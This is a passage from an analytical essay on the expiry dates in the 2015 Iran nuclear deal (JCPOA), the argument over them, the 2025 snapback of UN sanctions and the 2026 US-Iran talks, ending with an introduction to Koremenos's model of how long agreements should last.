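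Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Ryabkov called their statement a possible starting point but saw no grounds to expect formal negotiations soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*).

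## The Iran deal's schedule of expiry dates and the argument over it

Iran concluded the JCPOA, a deal on its nuclear programme, with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States on 14 July 2015. Unlike New START, which set the same limits for both parties, the JCPOA restricted only Iran's programme, and the other parties lifted sanctions in return. The deal added limits to the duties Iran already had under the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and nearly all of these added limits had an end date.

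### Enrichment and breakout time

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium in gas form to separate this lighter isotope from the heavier one, and long chains of them raise its share step by step. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while a bomb needs about 90 percent, and the same machines can produce both. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes well over half the work of reaching weapons grade, so a country with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium could produce material for a bomb sooner than one starting from natural uranium.

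Breakout time is roughly the enrichment work remaining for one bomb divided by the country's enrichment rate. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, estimate that the material for one bomb takes about 4,000 SWU. A plant that can do 4,000 SWU a year would need a year, and a plant four times as large would need three months. Starting from partly enriched uranium shortens both times. These estimates cover only the material, and building a working weapon would take longer.

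In July 2015 Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges, about 10,200 of them enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Section 3*, part of a guide that strongly favoured the deal. The association put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. *Parsing the Iran Deal* (Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues, 2015) estimated Iran's stock of enriched uranium at about 10,000 kilograms. The deal cut the working centrifuges to 5,060, all old, inefficient IR-1s. It cut the stock to 300 kilograms enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, about a quarter of what Iran would need for one bomb. Together these limits raised the breakout time to about a year.

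### What was to end, and when

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and set the UN restrictions. *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), contains Iran's nuclear limits. The table gives the schedule the parties planned in 2015, before the United States withdrew in 2018.

| Date | What ends or changes | Term | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
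| October 2020 | UN embargo on conventional arms | 5 years | Adoption Day |
| October 2023 (Transition Day) | UN missile restrictions and asset freezes; the EU's remaining proliferation sanctions | 8 years | Adoption Day |
| January 2024 | Iran may begin making advanced centrifuges without rotors | 8 years | Implementation Day |
| October 2025 (Termination Day) | Resolution 2231, including UN control of Iran's nuclear imports | 10 years | Adoption Day |
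| January 2026 | Cap of 5,060 working centrifuges, and the ban on enriching with advanced ones | 10 years | Implementation Day |
| January 2031 | Limits of 3.67 percent and 300 kg; bans on enrichment at the underground Fordow site and on extracting plutonium from spent fuel | 15 years | Implementation Day |
| January 2036 | Monitoring of centrifuge rotors and bellows | 20 years | Implementation Day |
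| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | Implementation Day |
| No end date | Pledge never to seek nuclear weapons; ban on certain work useful for designing them; export of spent fuel from the Arak reactor; early notice of new nuclear facilities | None | None |

The deal took effect on Adoption Day, 18 October 2015. Implementation Day followed on 16 January 2016, when IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had carried out its first steps. Some published timelines confuse the two dates. *A Comprehensive Timeline of the Iran Deal* (Smith and Jurecic, 2015) counts every term from Adoption Day, which makes the nuclear limits end too early. The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* counts the term of Resolution 2231 from Implementation Day, which makes it expire too late, in January 2026.

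The order of the dates matters more. The procedure for restoring UN sanctions without a veto was due to lapse with Resolution 2231 in October 2025, over five years before the limits on Iran's enrichment level and stockpile. For those last five years, Iran would have had to keep to the limits without facing the automatic return of UN sanctions, although other governments could still have imposed their own.

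Like the EU's sanctions, the UN measures due to lapse in 2020 and 2023 could have ended earlier if the inspectors had reached a favourable conclusion. The main enrichment limits were set to expire on fixed dates, whatever the inspectors concluded.

The deal allowed Iran to make and store up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 advanced centrifuges a year without rotors, the spinning tubes that separate the uranium isotopes. By January 2026 it could have had 400 of each in storage. If one IR-6 does the work of seven IR-1s, an illustrative figure from the Arms Control Association, the 400 IR-6s alone would match 2,800 IR-1s, more than half the capacity of the plant that Iran was allowed to run. In the example of ten units against six, each state feared that the other had parts in its warehouses. The Iran deal explicitly permitted such storage and had inspectors monitor it. This removed most of the uncertainty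 about what Iran had stored, but not the worry about how Iran would use it.

### Twenty years against five

Before the two sides agreed on what the restrictions would be, they agreed that the restrictions would be temporary. Their interim deal of November 2013, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX C*, provided for a final agreement with a "specified long-term duration". It already promised that Iran would be treated the same as other non-nuclear-weapon states once it had carried out the final agreement for its full term.

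The interim deal was a short freeze. For six months, renewable by mutual consent, Iran would not enrich uranium above 5 percent or expand its enrichment plants, and the other side would suspend some sanctions. The negotiators missed deadlines in July and November 2014 and gave themselves until June 2015, as The Iran Primer's *Obama on Iran in 2015* records. Like the missile freeze of 1972, the deal outlasted its term because both sides still wanted a successor agreement.

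Reports of the two sides' opening demands differ, but all show a wide gap. Iran wanted a deal as short as three years, according to the International Crisis Group, or five, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Time limit is possible solution to impasse in Iran nuclear talks* (2014), which said the United States and its allies wanted two decades or longer. Associated Press (2014) reported that American officials would say only that the term should be "in the double digits", and that Iran wanted fewer than ten years. In July 2014 Iran also offered to hold its enrichment capacity steady for up to seven years, and its negotiators complained to Al-Monitor (2014) about the cool Western response.

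Neither side could justify the number of years it wanted very well. The International Crisis Group points out that both agreed Iran should live with limits until others trusted its intentions. Nobody could say how long that would take, so each side chose a term by criteria that the group calls subjective. Seven years of good behaviour might reassure one government, while another might still suspect Iran of waiting for the limits to expire.

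An end date nonetheless made the terms easier to accept. Iranian leaders had long argued that limits on their programme infringed their rights under the NPT, and a temporary limit let them agree to restrictions without giving up that claim. Al-Monitor's *Iran negotiator* (2014) quotes the Iranian negotiator Abbas Araghchi telling a domestic news agency, "The final agreement will have a time frame." By July 2014 Iranian, American and Russian negotiators were all stressing publicly that the terms, however hard, would be temporary. The parties also described Iran's limits as "voluntary measures" and agreed that they would set no precedent for other countries. The six powers gave up little by agreeing to this wording, and it helped address Iran's grievance about unequal status.

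The negotiators gave each restriction its own term rather than setting one for the whole deal. American officials could then point to the long terms, and Iranian officials to the short ones.

The negotiators handled research on better centrifuges in a similar way. According to The Iran Primer, Iranian ministers reportedly told parliament in 2015 that work with the IR-8 would begin at once, while the United States indicated that Iran could not use advanced centrifuges for at least ten years. The final text was roughly consistent with both statements. Iran could test single IR-8s from the start, but for ten years it had to mix the enriched and depleted uranium back together afterwards, so it could not keep any enriched uranium from the tests.

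The earlier bids came up again in later talks in Pakistan, where Washington proposed a 20-year freeze on enrichment and Tehran offered five years, according to NDTV's *US Wanted 20-Year Freeze On Iran's Nuke Dreams*.

### Breakout time by period

Analysts broadly agreed that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, would be about a year for the first ten years of the deal. They disagreed about what would happen after that. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Timeline* gave the most alarming published figure, a breakout time of three weeks within 16 years.

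| Period | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| Under the interim deal, to 2015 | 2–3 months |
| Years 1–10 (2016 to January 2026) | About 12 months |
| Years 11–13 (to January 2029) | Still over 12 months, according to the Arms Control Association |
| Years 14–15 (to January 2031) | Shorter, but more than 2–3 months, according to the same group |
| After year 15 | "A matter of months" (President Obama) or three weeks (Bipartisan Policy Center) |

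The estimate for years 11 to 13 is less certain than it looks. The Arms Control Association says Iran would have to remove enough IR-1s to offset each advanced centrifuge it installed, keeping its total capacity constant until year 13. But Annex I contains no such rule. It refers to a long-term enrichment plan that Iran would submit to the IAEA, which could share it with the other parties. Chin and Lincy regard that plan as a set of voluntary, non-binding commitments. Perkovich and colleagues claim a one-year breakout time only for the first ten years, which is the safer reading of the published text.

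Obama drew attention to the deal's later years in an April 2015 interview with National Public Radio. He said that a "more relevant fear" than a hidden stock of uranium was that in "year 13, 14, 15" Iran would have advanced centrifuges and breakout times would have shrunk "almost down to zero" (transcript in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*). Yet in the same interview he said that the deal was "purchasing" 13 to 15 years in which Iran would stay at least a year from a bomb, as KCUR (2015) reported. The State Department then insisted that he had not meant the first remark as it sounded, according to Antiwar.com's *Obama*.

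That August an interviewer again asked Obama what would happen after 15 years. He replied that the breakout time would return to "roughly where it is now", meaning a matter of months, and added that Iran would still have to test a weapon and fit it to a missile (quoted in TheBlaze, 2015). This answer was more careful and close to a concession, since by his own account the deal would hold Iran back for a decade or more and then leave it about where it had started.

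### The case against the dates

Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, had already made the expiry dates central to his opposition. He told the US Congress in March 2015 that almost all the restrictions would lapse automatically in about a decade. He wanted them to stay until Iran stopped attacking its neighbours, supporting terrorism and threatening to destroy Israel. That would have replaced the dates with conditions, and somebody would have had to judge whether Iran had met them. Iran would hardly have trusted Israel or the United States to do so. Republicans including John Boehner, the Speaker of the House, later cited Obama's April remark as proof that the plan was weak.

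These critics argued that Iran would not need to cheat, because if it kept every promise until January 2031, it could then enrich uranium to any level, in any quantity and at any declared site. Chin and Lincy point out that this includes weapons-grade uranium, which the NPT does not forbid a party to produce under inspection for a civil purpose. The critics' argument was close to the "eight months pregnant" argument that American officials had used with Italy in 1967.

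Iran would also be stronger when the limits ended than when they began. It would have had years to develop better centrifuges, and Perkovich and colleagues, who took no side on the deal as a whole, warned that new sanctions might do less harm to a recovered Iranian economy. The parties said the programme should grow at a "reasonable pace" and in line with practical needs, but they had not settled how to measure either, so a government that thought the programme was growing too fast would have had little to enforce.

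Iran's neighbours across the Gulf also worried about the example the deal set. Their governments gave it a guarded public welcome that summer, but Turki al-Faisal, a former head of Saudi intelligence, had warned in March that his country would want whatever Iran was allowed. If several states in the region built enrichment plants to match Iran, each could move close to a bomb without breaking the NPT. The expiry dates made this more likely, because neighbours had to plan for an unrestricted Iran in 2031, and building a nuclear industry would take at least that long.

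### The replies

Supporters answered that some limits would remain after the special ones expired. Iran would still be in the NPT, and IAEA inspectors would still check its declared nuclear material. The deal's ban on simulating nuclear explosions and on other weapon-related work had no end date and was more specific than anything in the NPT. Iran had also promised to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one.

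The promise of permanent inspections was weaker than it sounded. Inspectors' wider access to undeclared sites depended on the Additional Protocol, an agreement with the IAEA that Iran would apply provisionally from the start. By October 2023, Iran had to ask its parliament to ratify the protocol, but as Perkovich and colleagues note, the deal did not explicitly require Iran to bring it into force. A procedure for settling access disputes within 24 days would lapse after 15 years.

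Inspections are also less useful when the breakout time is short. If inspectors discover an attempt to build a bomb in its first week, other governments have more than eleven months to respond when Iran needs a year, but only two weeks when it needs three. Obama's defenders were right that inspectors would remain, but the critics were more worried about whether governments would have time to act on a warning.

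Supporters also argued that ten or fifteen years gave time to negotiate something better, or for Iran's government to change. The interim deal had just shown that a short agreement could lead to a longer one. But the JCPOA had no option to extend its nuclear limits and no provision for a vote on extension like the one in the NPT. Ministers could review progress every two years, but they could recommend a change to the length of the UN restrictions only by consensus, which gave Iran a veto. Iran would get most of what it wanted by waiting, so the other side would have had to offer something new. The United States did have something to offer, since it still barred its own companies from most trade with Iran.

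Finally, supporters argued that rejecting the deal would not produce permanent limits. Rejection would probably have ended the interim freeze, with Iran already two to three months from a bomb's worth of material. The Security Council had demanded in 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, but Iran kept building centrifuges under sanctions until it had 19,000. Perkovich and colleagues list renewed nuclear expansion and war among the alternatives the deal would help avoid. Critics replied that more pressure would bring better terms. Sanctions probably did help bring Iran to negotiate, but its negotiators had wanted an end date throughout, and the six powers had conceded one in 2013.

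### What was known and what was forecast

Much of the argument was over facts that anyone could check in the deal's text. Critics were right that the main limits would end on set dates regardless of what inspectors concluded about Iran, and that Iran could build better centrifuges in the meantime. Supporters were right that Iran's NPT duties would continue. It was inaccurate to say that the whole deal expired after ten or fifteen years or that it permanently blocked Iran's path to a bomb.

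The breakout times after year ten were forecasts, because they depended on how many centrifuges Iran would build and how well they would work. At 4,000 SWU per bomb, a breakout time of three months requires a capacity of about 16,000 SWU a year, and a breakout time of three weeks requires about 70,000. A large stock of enriched uranium, which Iran could hold after year 15, would allow the same breakout times with much less capacity. In the summer of 2015 the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, told senators that Iran was unlikely to have advanced centrifuges ready for large-scale use in ten years. If he was right, the critics' dates were too early, but their argument would still apply a few years later.

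That October Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, called for a plan to reach 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years. Chin and Lincy calculate that this could supply material for about 47 bombs a year. The same capacity would fuel only one or two large power reactors, so the target is consistent with a civil programme, a wish to be able to build a bomb quickly, or both. Critics generally assumed that Iran would move closer to a bomb once the limits expired, and supporters that it would have reasons not to. Inspectors could count centrifuges, but neither they nor the text of the deal could establish what Iran's government would want in 15 years.

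## What happened as the Iran deal's dates came near

The JCPOA's limits took effect on 16 January 2016, and the first big limit on enrichment was due to end ten years later. The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018, more than seven and a half years before that limit was due to end, and Iran began breaking the limits a year later. Some of the deal's dates still took effect on schedule, because the Security Council had written them into Resolution 2231 and no further decision was needed.

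### The American demand for limits without an end date

To stay in the deal, the United States had to keep suspending its nuclear sanctions on Iran. President Donald Trump did so on 12 January 2018, but in a White House statement he called it "a last chance" and said he would leave unless Congress and the European allies fixed the deal. He wanted inspectors to have immediate access to any site they asked to see, sanctions on Iran's long-range missiles, and limits with no expiry date that would keep Iran from even coming close to a nuclear weapon. He said his policy was to stop Iran from getting one "not just for ten years, but forever".

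The plan gave Iran no part in the negotiations. Congress would pass a law restoring American sanctions automatically if Iran broke the new terms, and the Europeans would sign a supplementary agreement with Washington that threatened further sanctions. Iran had accepted the limits in 2015 on the understanding that they would end, but it would now have faced them permanently and received nothing more in return. The Europeans could have promised to punish Iran if it enriched uranium freely in 2035, but their agreement with Washington would not have committed Iran to refrain.

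No such agreement followed. Announcing the withdrawal that May, Trump (2018), in *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, called the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable". He predicted a nuclear arms race in the Middle East if the deal survived, because "everyone would want their weapons ready by the time Iran had theirs", but he named none of Iran's neighbours as having started to prepare. American officials had given Italy a similar warning in 1967 about an early exit from the NPT.

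Trump also complained about Iran's missiles, its activities in Syria and Yemen, weak inspections, and its past work on nuclear weapons, which Israel had just published documents about. Removing the expiry dates would have met only one of his objections, so the dates alone probably did not make him leave the deal. But they were the hardest part for his European allies to fix, because they could offer new sanctions over missiles but could not extend the limits without Iran's agreement.

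### Iran breaks the limits

Iran kept to the deal for a year after the United States withdrew on 8 May 2018. Even Britain, France and Germany, which later accused Iran of breaking nearly all its commitments, date its breaches from May 2019. In a letter, Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) gives the date as 8 May 2019 and calls the steps "phased, proportionate, and reversible remedial measures".

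Iran had prepared a legal argument in 2015 for ending its compliance with the deal. The text, which the UN Security Council endorsed, records Iran's statement that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The other parties allowed Iran to include this statement, but the text does not record that they agreed with it.

By 2025 Iran had far exceeded the deal's limits. The three European governments, known as the E3 (2025), listed the breaches in a letter of 8 August to the UN Secretary-General. The table compares these breaches with the dates when the limits were due to end.

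| Limit on Iran | Due to end | Iran's position by early June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No enriching with advanced centrifuges | January 2026 | Thousands of new advanced machines |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent | January 2031 | Enrichment up to 60 percent |
| Stock of no more than 300 kg | January 2031 | About 8,400 kg, including over 400 kg at 60 percent |
| No enrichment at Fordow | January 2031 | Enrichment at Fordow |
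| Extra monitoring of centrifuge parts and uranium ore | January 2036 and January 2041 | Almost all the deal's extra monitoring ended |

The E3 put the stock at more than 40 times the limit, although 8,400 kilograms is only 28 times 300 kilograms. Their figure is right if the 8,400 kilograms is the weight of the uranium alone. The limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, and 300 kilograms of that gas contain about 203 kilograms of uranium.

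The most serious breach was enriching uranium to 60 percent, which no other state without nuclear weapons had done. The E3 later said that Iran held more than nine "significant quantities" of highly enriched uranium, an IAEA unit for the approximate amount of material from which a state could make one bomb.

Iran had some reason to call its measures reversible, since it could have diluted this uranium. But its engineers would have kept what they learned from running thousands of advanced centrifuges.

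The fifteen-year limits lasted less than four years in practice. Trump had objected that the deal would eventually leave Iran free to enrich uranium as it liked, but his withdrawal gave Iran a reason, or at least an excuse, to do so more than eleven years early.

### The UN dates of 2020 and 2023

The UN embargo on selling conventional arms to Iran was due to end on 18 October 2020. That August, the United States asked the Security Council to extend it, but the Dominican Republic was the only other member to vote in favour. The United States then tried to use snapback, a procedure for restoring earlier UN sanctions that could not be vetoed. This would have kept the embargo in place and cancelled every later date on which UN restrictions were due to end.

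The United States argued that it still counted as a participant in the deal because Resolution 2231 named it as one. Most other Council members replied that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant, according to *Iran* (2025), a briefing by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council. The embargo ended on schedule.

President Joe Biden's administration then negotiated indirectly with Iran about restoring the deal, but the talks collapsed in 2022. The E3 blame Iran for refusing draft agreements in March and August 2022, while Iran blames the United States and the E3 for excessive demands. Delay also made agreement harder, because the old deal became less valuable each month to the governments that wanted Iran restricted. If the parties had restored it in August 2022 with its original timetable, the limits on centrifuges would have had less than three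 and a half years left, and the limit on enrichment levels less than eight and a half.

Transition Day followed on 18 October 2023. The UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme lapsed automatically. The other changes planned for that day depended on governments taking action:

- The European Union was to end its remaining proliferation-related sanctions.
- The United States was to seek legislation ending some of its own sanctions.
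- Iran was to ask its parliament to ratify the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

None of this happened. The United States had left the deal, and Iran was no longer applying the protocol, even provisionally. The European governments kept their sanctions, citing Iran's breaches.

It is debatable whether the Europeans broke the deal by keeping their sanctions past the eight-year date. The clause on those sanctions does not make the date depend on Iran's conduct. A separate clause let a party stop performing its commitments if the dispute procedure had failed to settle a serious complaint. The E3 lodged such a complaint in January 2020 but later suspended the procedure, which weakens their case. In August 2025 they claimed to have "continuously complied" with the deal, which is true only if that clause, or something like it, excused them. Iran counts the retained sanctions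 among the E3's breaches.

### How snapback works

To impose sanctions, the Security Council normally needs nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. The JCPOA's negotiators got round this by reversing the question. Under snapback the Council votes on whether to continue the relief from sanctions, and the sanctions return if the vote fails. The full procedure has five steps:

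1. A participant takes its complaint to the Joint Commission, a committee of all the parties, which has 15 days to settle it.
2. If the commission fails, the parties' foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both at once have another 15 days. The commission then has up to 5 days to consider the board's opinion, which is not binding.
3. If the complaining state is still dissatisfied and regards the breach as "significant non-performance", it may notify the Security Council.
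4. The Council must vote within 30 days on a draft resolution to continue the relief. If no member has proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
5. If the Council adopts no such resolution, six older resolutions come back into force at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the draft in the fourth step. Iran's only reliable defence was to satisfy the complaining state, which could halt the process by telling the Council that the problem was resolved.

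A completed snapback also cancelled the resolution's end date. The Council was to close the Iranian nuclear issue on 18 October 2025, ten years after Adoption Day, unless snapback had restored the old resolutions by then. Snapback would replace the JCPOA's temporary limits with the old resolutions' much stricter demand that Iran suspend all enrichment, and that demand has no expiry date.

### The last weeks before October 2025

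The E3 opened their letter of 8 August 2025 by pointing out that Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October. Snapback would expire with it. They wrote that they could not let the Council's decisions lapse without a robust new agreement.

In July the E3 had offered Iran a limited extension of the resolution, including snapback. In return, Iran would have had to resume talks with the United States, let inspectors back into its nuclear sites and account for its highly enriched uranium. The E3 gave Iran until the end of August. Iran did not accept, and on 28 August the E3 notified the Security Council that Iran was in significant non-performance.

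The expiry date largely explains when the E3 triggered snapback. The 30-day period had to finish before 18 October, and the E3 also wanted it to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency at the start of that month. The US government's *The United States Welcomes the Initiation of Snapback* (2025) notes that they could have triggered it at any point since 2019. Until the summer of 2025, they held it in reserve so that they could threaten Iran with it during talks. After 18 October they would no longer have that threat, whether or not they had used it. Only an extension could have preserved it, and Russia or China could have vetoed that.

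The E3 also had reasons to act besides the date. In June 2025 the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations under the NPT. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer say where the highly enriched uranium was. Without a deadline, these events would still have alarmed the E3, but they could have waited longer to see whether Iran would let the inspectors return.

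There was some sign that it might when, on 10 September, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, announced an accord with Iran on resuming inspections. Security Council Report's later briefing, *Iran* (2025), notes that the accord set no deadlines for Iran and that nobody could have verified its implementation within the 30 days.

South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency, put the draft on continuing sanctions relief to a vote on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. With only four votes in favour, the draft would have failed even without a veto.

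Russia and China had meanwhile proposed extending the deal and the resolution by six months, to 18 April 2026. Both camps were willing to postpone the date, but the E3 wanted concessions from Iran in exchange, while Russia and China wanted no conditions. Russia's first draft would have stopped the Council from taking any action on the deal during the six months, which would have disabled snapback. Russia and China removed that provision, but the Western members still objected that Iran would have to give nothing in return. The Council rejected the proposal on 26 September with the same four votes in favour and nine against. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions would return at midnight GMT at the start of 28 September.

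Each side said the other had not negotiated properly. Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* quotes the E3's statement that Iran "did not engage seriously" with their offer. It also quotes Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, saying Iran had made "good and doable proposals". Iran had some reason to stall, since it would be free of snapback if the E3 hesitated for a few more weeks. But the return of the sanctions also had a drawback for the E3, because Iran decided to suspend its new accord with the IAEA.

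### Whether the resolution expired

On 18 October 2025 China, Iran and Russia declared that the resolution had ended on schedule. Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) argued in *Letter dated 18 October 2025* that the E3 had no right to use snapback because they had stopped meeting their own commitments and had not exhausted the dispute procedure. The E3 replied in *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) that snapback had taken effect on 28 September and had cancelled the end date. Whether the resolution ended on schedule therefore depends on whether the E3 were entitled to trigger snapback in August.

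The first two steps of the dispute procedure can take 35 days. If the E3 had needed to restart the procedure on 28 August, those steps could have lasted until 2 October and the Council's 30 days until 1 November, two weeks too late. The E3 relied instead on the complaint they had lodged in January 2020 and on the years of talks that followed.

The text of the resolution favours the E3, because it requires only that a participant notify the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance. Under the JCPOA, the notice should also describe the state's good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure, which the E3 could do, though imperfectly. Iran compared their case with the American attempt of 2020, but the United States had announced that it was leaving the deal, and the E3 never did. Iran's stronger argument is that it was unfair for the E3 to keep sanctions they were due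 to lift in 2023 and then use a procedure meant for parties that upheld the deal.

Iran also claimed that more ended on that date than the text provided for. Its *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025), reproduced by Iran Watch, said that the restrictions on its nuclear programme had ended along with the resolution. But under the JCPOA, its milestones do not affect the duration of its other commitments, and the limits on enrichment levels and stocks were due to last until January 2031. The same mistake was already common in the West, and Iran was now making it to its own advantage. Iran could have argued more plausibly that the renewed American sanctions had already released it from those limits.

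The two sides have continued to act as if different rules applied. The UN Secretariat told governments that the old sanctions were in force again. Russia and China answered that the Council had finished with the issue, and the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation*, the transcript of a later meeting, shows Russia calling for a vote to block a briefing on it. Iran's foreign ministry claims wider support, citing a statement by the 121 members of the Non-Aligned Movement that the resolution's provisions should end as scheduled. Governments that side with the E3 hold that Iran must now suspend all enrichment, with no set end date, while the others hold that no UN restriction remains.

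### The 2026 talks over the number of years

Iran and the United States were negotiating again when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran had offered time-limited restrictions that month, although reports differ on how many years they would have lasted. In April, at talks in Pakistan, the United States asked Iran to halt enrichment for 20 years, and Iran offered up to five.

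This was a large change from 2018, when Trump left the JCPOA partly because its limits would end. He was now proposing an end date himself, though for a much stricter limit. In April, the White House still called its opposition to enrichment in Iran a "red line". *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relays a Times of Israel report that, by May, Trump would accept a 20-year suspension instead of a permanent ban if Iran gave a "real" guarantee.

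The two bids were close to the opening bids of 2014, but in 2026 the two sides were discussing whether Iran could enrich any uranium, rather than how much. The strikes of June 2025 had also stopped Iran from enriching to near weapons grade, so it would have given up less by agreeing to a short halt than it would have before the war. A five-year halt starting in 2026 would have ended in 2031, when the JCPOA's main enrichment limits were due to end, and a 20-year halt would have ended in 2046.

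By early June the talks had narrowed to enrichment limits, the uranium stock, the dismantling of key sites and short-notice inspections, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026). New attacks then put the talks in doubt, but a week later the two governments had a memorandum ready to sign. American officials read the draft to reporters, and AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium. The United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently, so a president could withdraw the relief, much as Trump had in 2018.

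The memorandum did not settle how long Iran would have to limit or halt its enrichment. Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) says the memorandum gave the two sides 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement. The association welcomed the memorandum but thought an effective deal would be hard to reach in that time. The truce ended before the 60 days were up, and Araghchi later said that fighting had resumed 15 days after the memorandum was agreed.

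The next reported proposal would have allowed some enrichment. On 9 November Weiss relayed a report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya that the Trump administration had agreed to let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 percent on its own territory, the same level as in the JCPOA. Under the proposal, which came from Pakistan and Qatar:

- Iran would dilute its 60 percent uranium and readmit inspectors.
- The United States would release $6 billion to $9 billion of frozen Iranian money once the two sides had a deal, and end its naval blockade.
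- The Strait of Hormuz would reopen to all shipping.

Weiss does not say how long the 3.67 percent limit would last, so the proposal, as reported, left open the question that had divided the two sides in April. The evidence for the proposal is also thin. Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) carried the story the next day but relied on the same Al Arabiya report, whose sources were unnamed.

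By 21 November the talks had stalled. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* again relays Al Arabiya, this time citing one unnamed senior source who said Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. If both of Al Arabiya's reports are accurate, the United States abandoned the 3.67 percent compromise within two weeks. It is at least as likely that one report was wrong, or that the first described what the mediators hoped for.

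RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council ruled out sending the country's enriched uranium abroad. Araghchi said Iran would negotiate about enrichment and its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium as part of a wider settlement, but would not sign a deal just to end the deadlock. In an interview relayed by Hindustan Times, he questioned the value of signing anything if the other side might break it within months and start fighting again.

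In 2015 the parties argued mainly about how long Iran's promises would last. Iran now wants to know whether the United States would keep its side of a deal for the full term. That is a fair concern, because the United States left the JCPOA after 28 months, and under American law the next president could cancel a similar deal just as quickly. A 20-year halt would span several presidencies, so Iran would need some assurance about all of them.

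### How much the dates explain

The timetable does not explain why Iran broke the limits. When Iran began breaking them, the first enrichment limit to expire still had more than six years to run. Iran would have gained by waiting if the other side had kept to the deal, because it would have had sanctions relief and, later, an unrestricted programme. The timetable does not explain the war either. The United States and Israel attacked six weeks after the original end date for the centrifuge limits, but Iran had been ignoring those limits for years.

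The deal was therefore never a test of what Iran would do when the restrictions ended, so events proved neither its critics nor its supporters right about that.

Iran's conduct after 2019 is useful evidence on the technical side of the 2015 argument. By 2025 it was operating thousands of advanced centrifuges, a scale that Ernest Moniz had thought unlikely within ten years. Moniz was describing a programme held back by the deal's limits on research and testing, so his forecast might have been right if the deal had survived. Still, the critics had good grounds for believing that Iran could expand quickly once it was free to. Its behaviour under renewed sanctions is much weaker evidence about whether it would have wanted to expand after ten years of trade and inspections.

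The dates mattered most to the governments trying to keep Iran restricted. The United States attempted snapback two months before the arms embargo ended, and the E3 used it seven weeks before they would have lost the power to do so. In the example of ten units against six, the danger was that a restricted state would prepare to build as soon as its limits ended, but in Iran's case the states on the other side hurried to act before their own powers expired.

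If snapback had no end date, the E3 could have kept it as a threat through the autumn of 2025 while inspectors tried out Grossi's accord. But Iran would have been much less likely to sign in 2015 if any one Western government could restore the sanctions at any time in the future.

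## Why dates calmed some agreements and unsettled others

The parties to the NPT made the treaty permanent when its first term ended in 1995. After the naval limits ended in 1936, countries raced to build battleships. Political scientists and economists have built several models of how long an agreement should last and what happens as it runs out. Most of these scholars were thinking of trade, war or the climate, so each model fits some of the cases better than others.

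### When nobody knows who will gain

Barbara Koremenos describes her 2001 article *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations*, 2006) as the first theoretical work on the negotiated length of international agreements. In her model, two states know how much they will gain in total from an agreement, but not how much each will get.

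Suppose two states set up a research venture that will earn $25 billion. Each invests the same amount and expects to gain $12.5 billion, but the resulting technology may suit one country's industry much better than the other's, and it takes time to find out. If the first state expected a national output of $1 trillion and gets $1.05 trillion, the extra may have come from the venture or from a good harvest.

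Koremenos writes the two states' results in any period, measured from what each would normally expect without an agreement, as:

Y₁ = m + e + u₁

Y₂ = g − (m + e) + u₂

Here g is the total gain and m is the share the first state expects. The error in that expectation, e, stays the same throughout the agreement, while the noise terms u₁ and u₂ change every period. The states want to learn e but can only observe Y.

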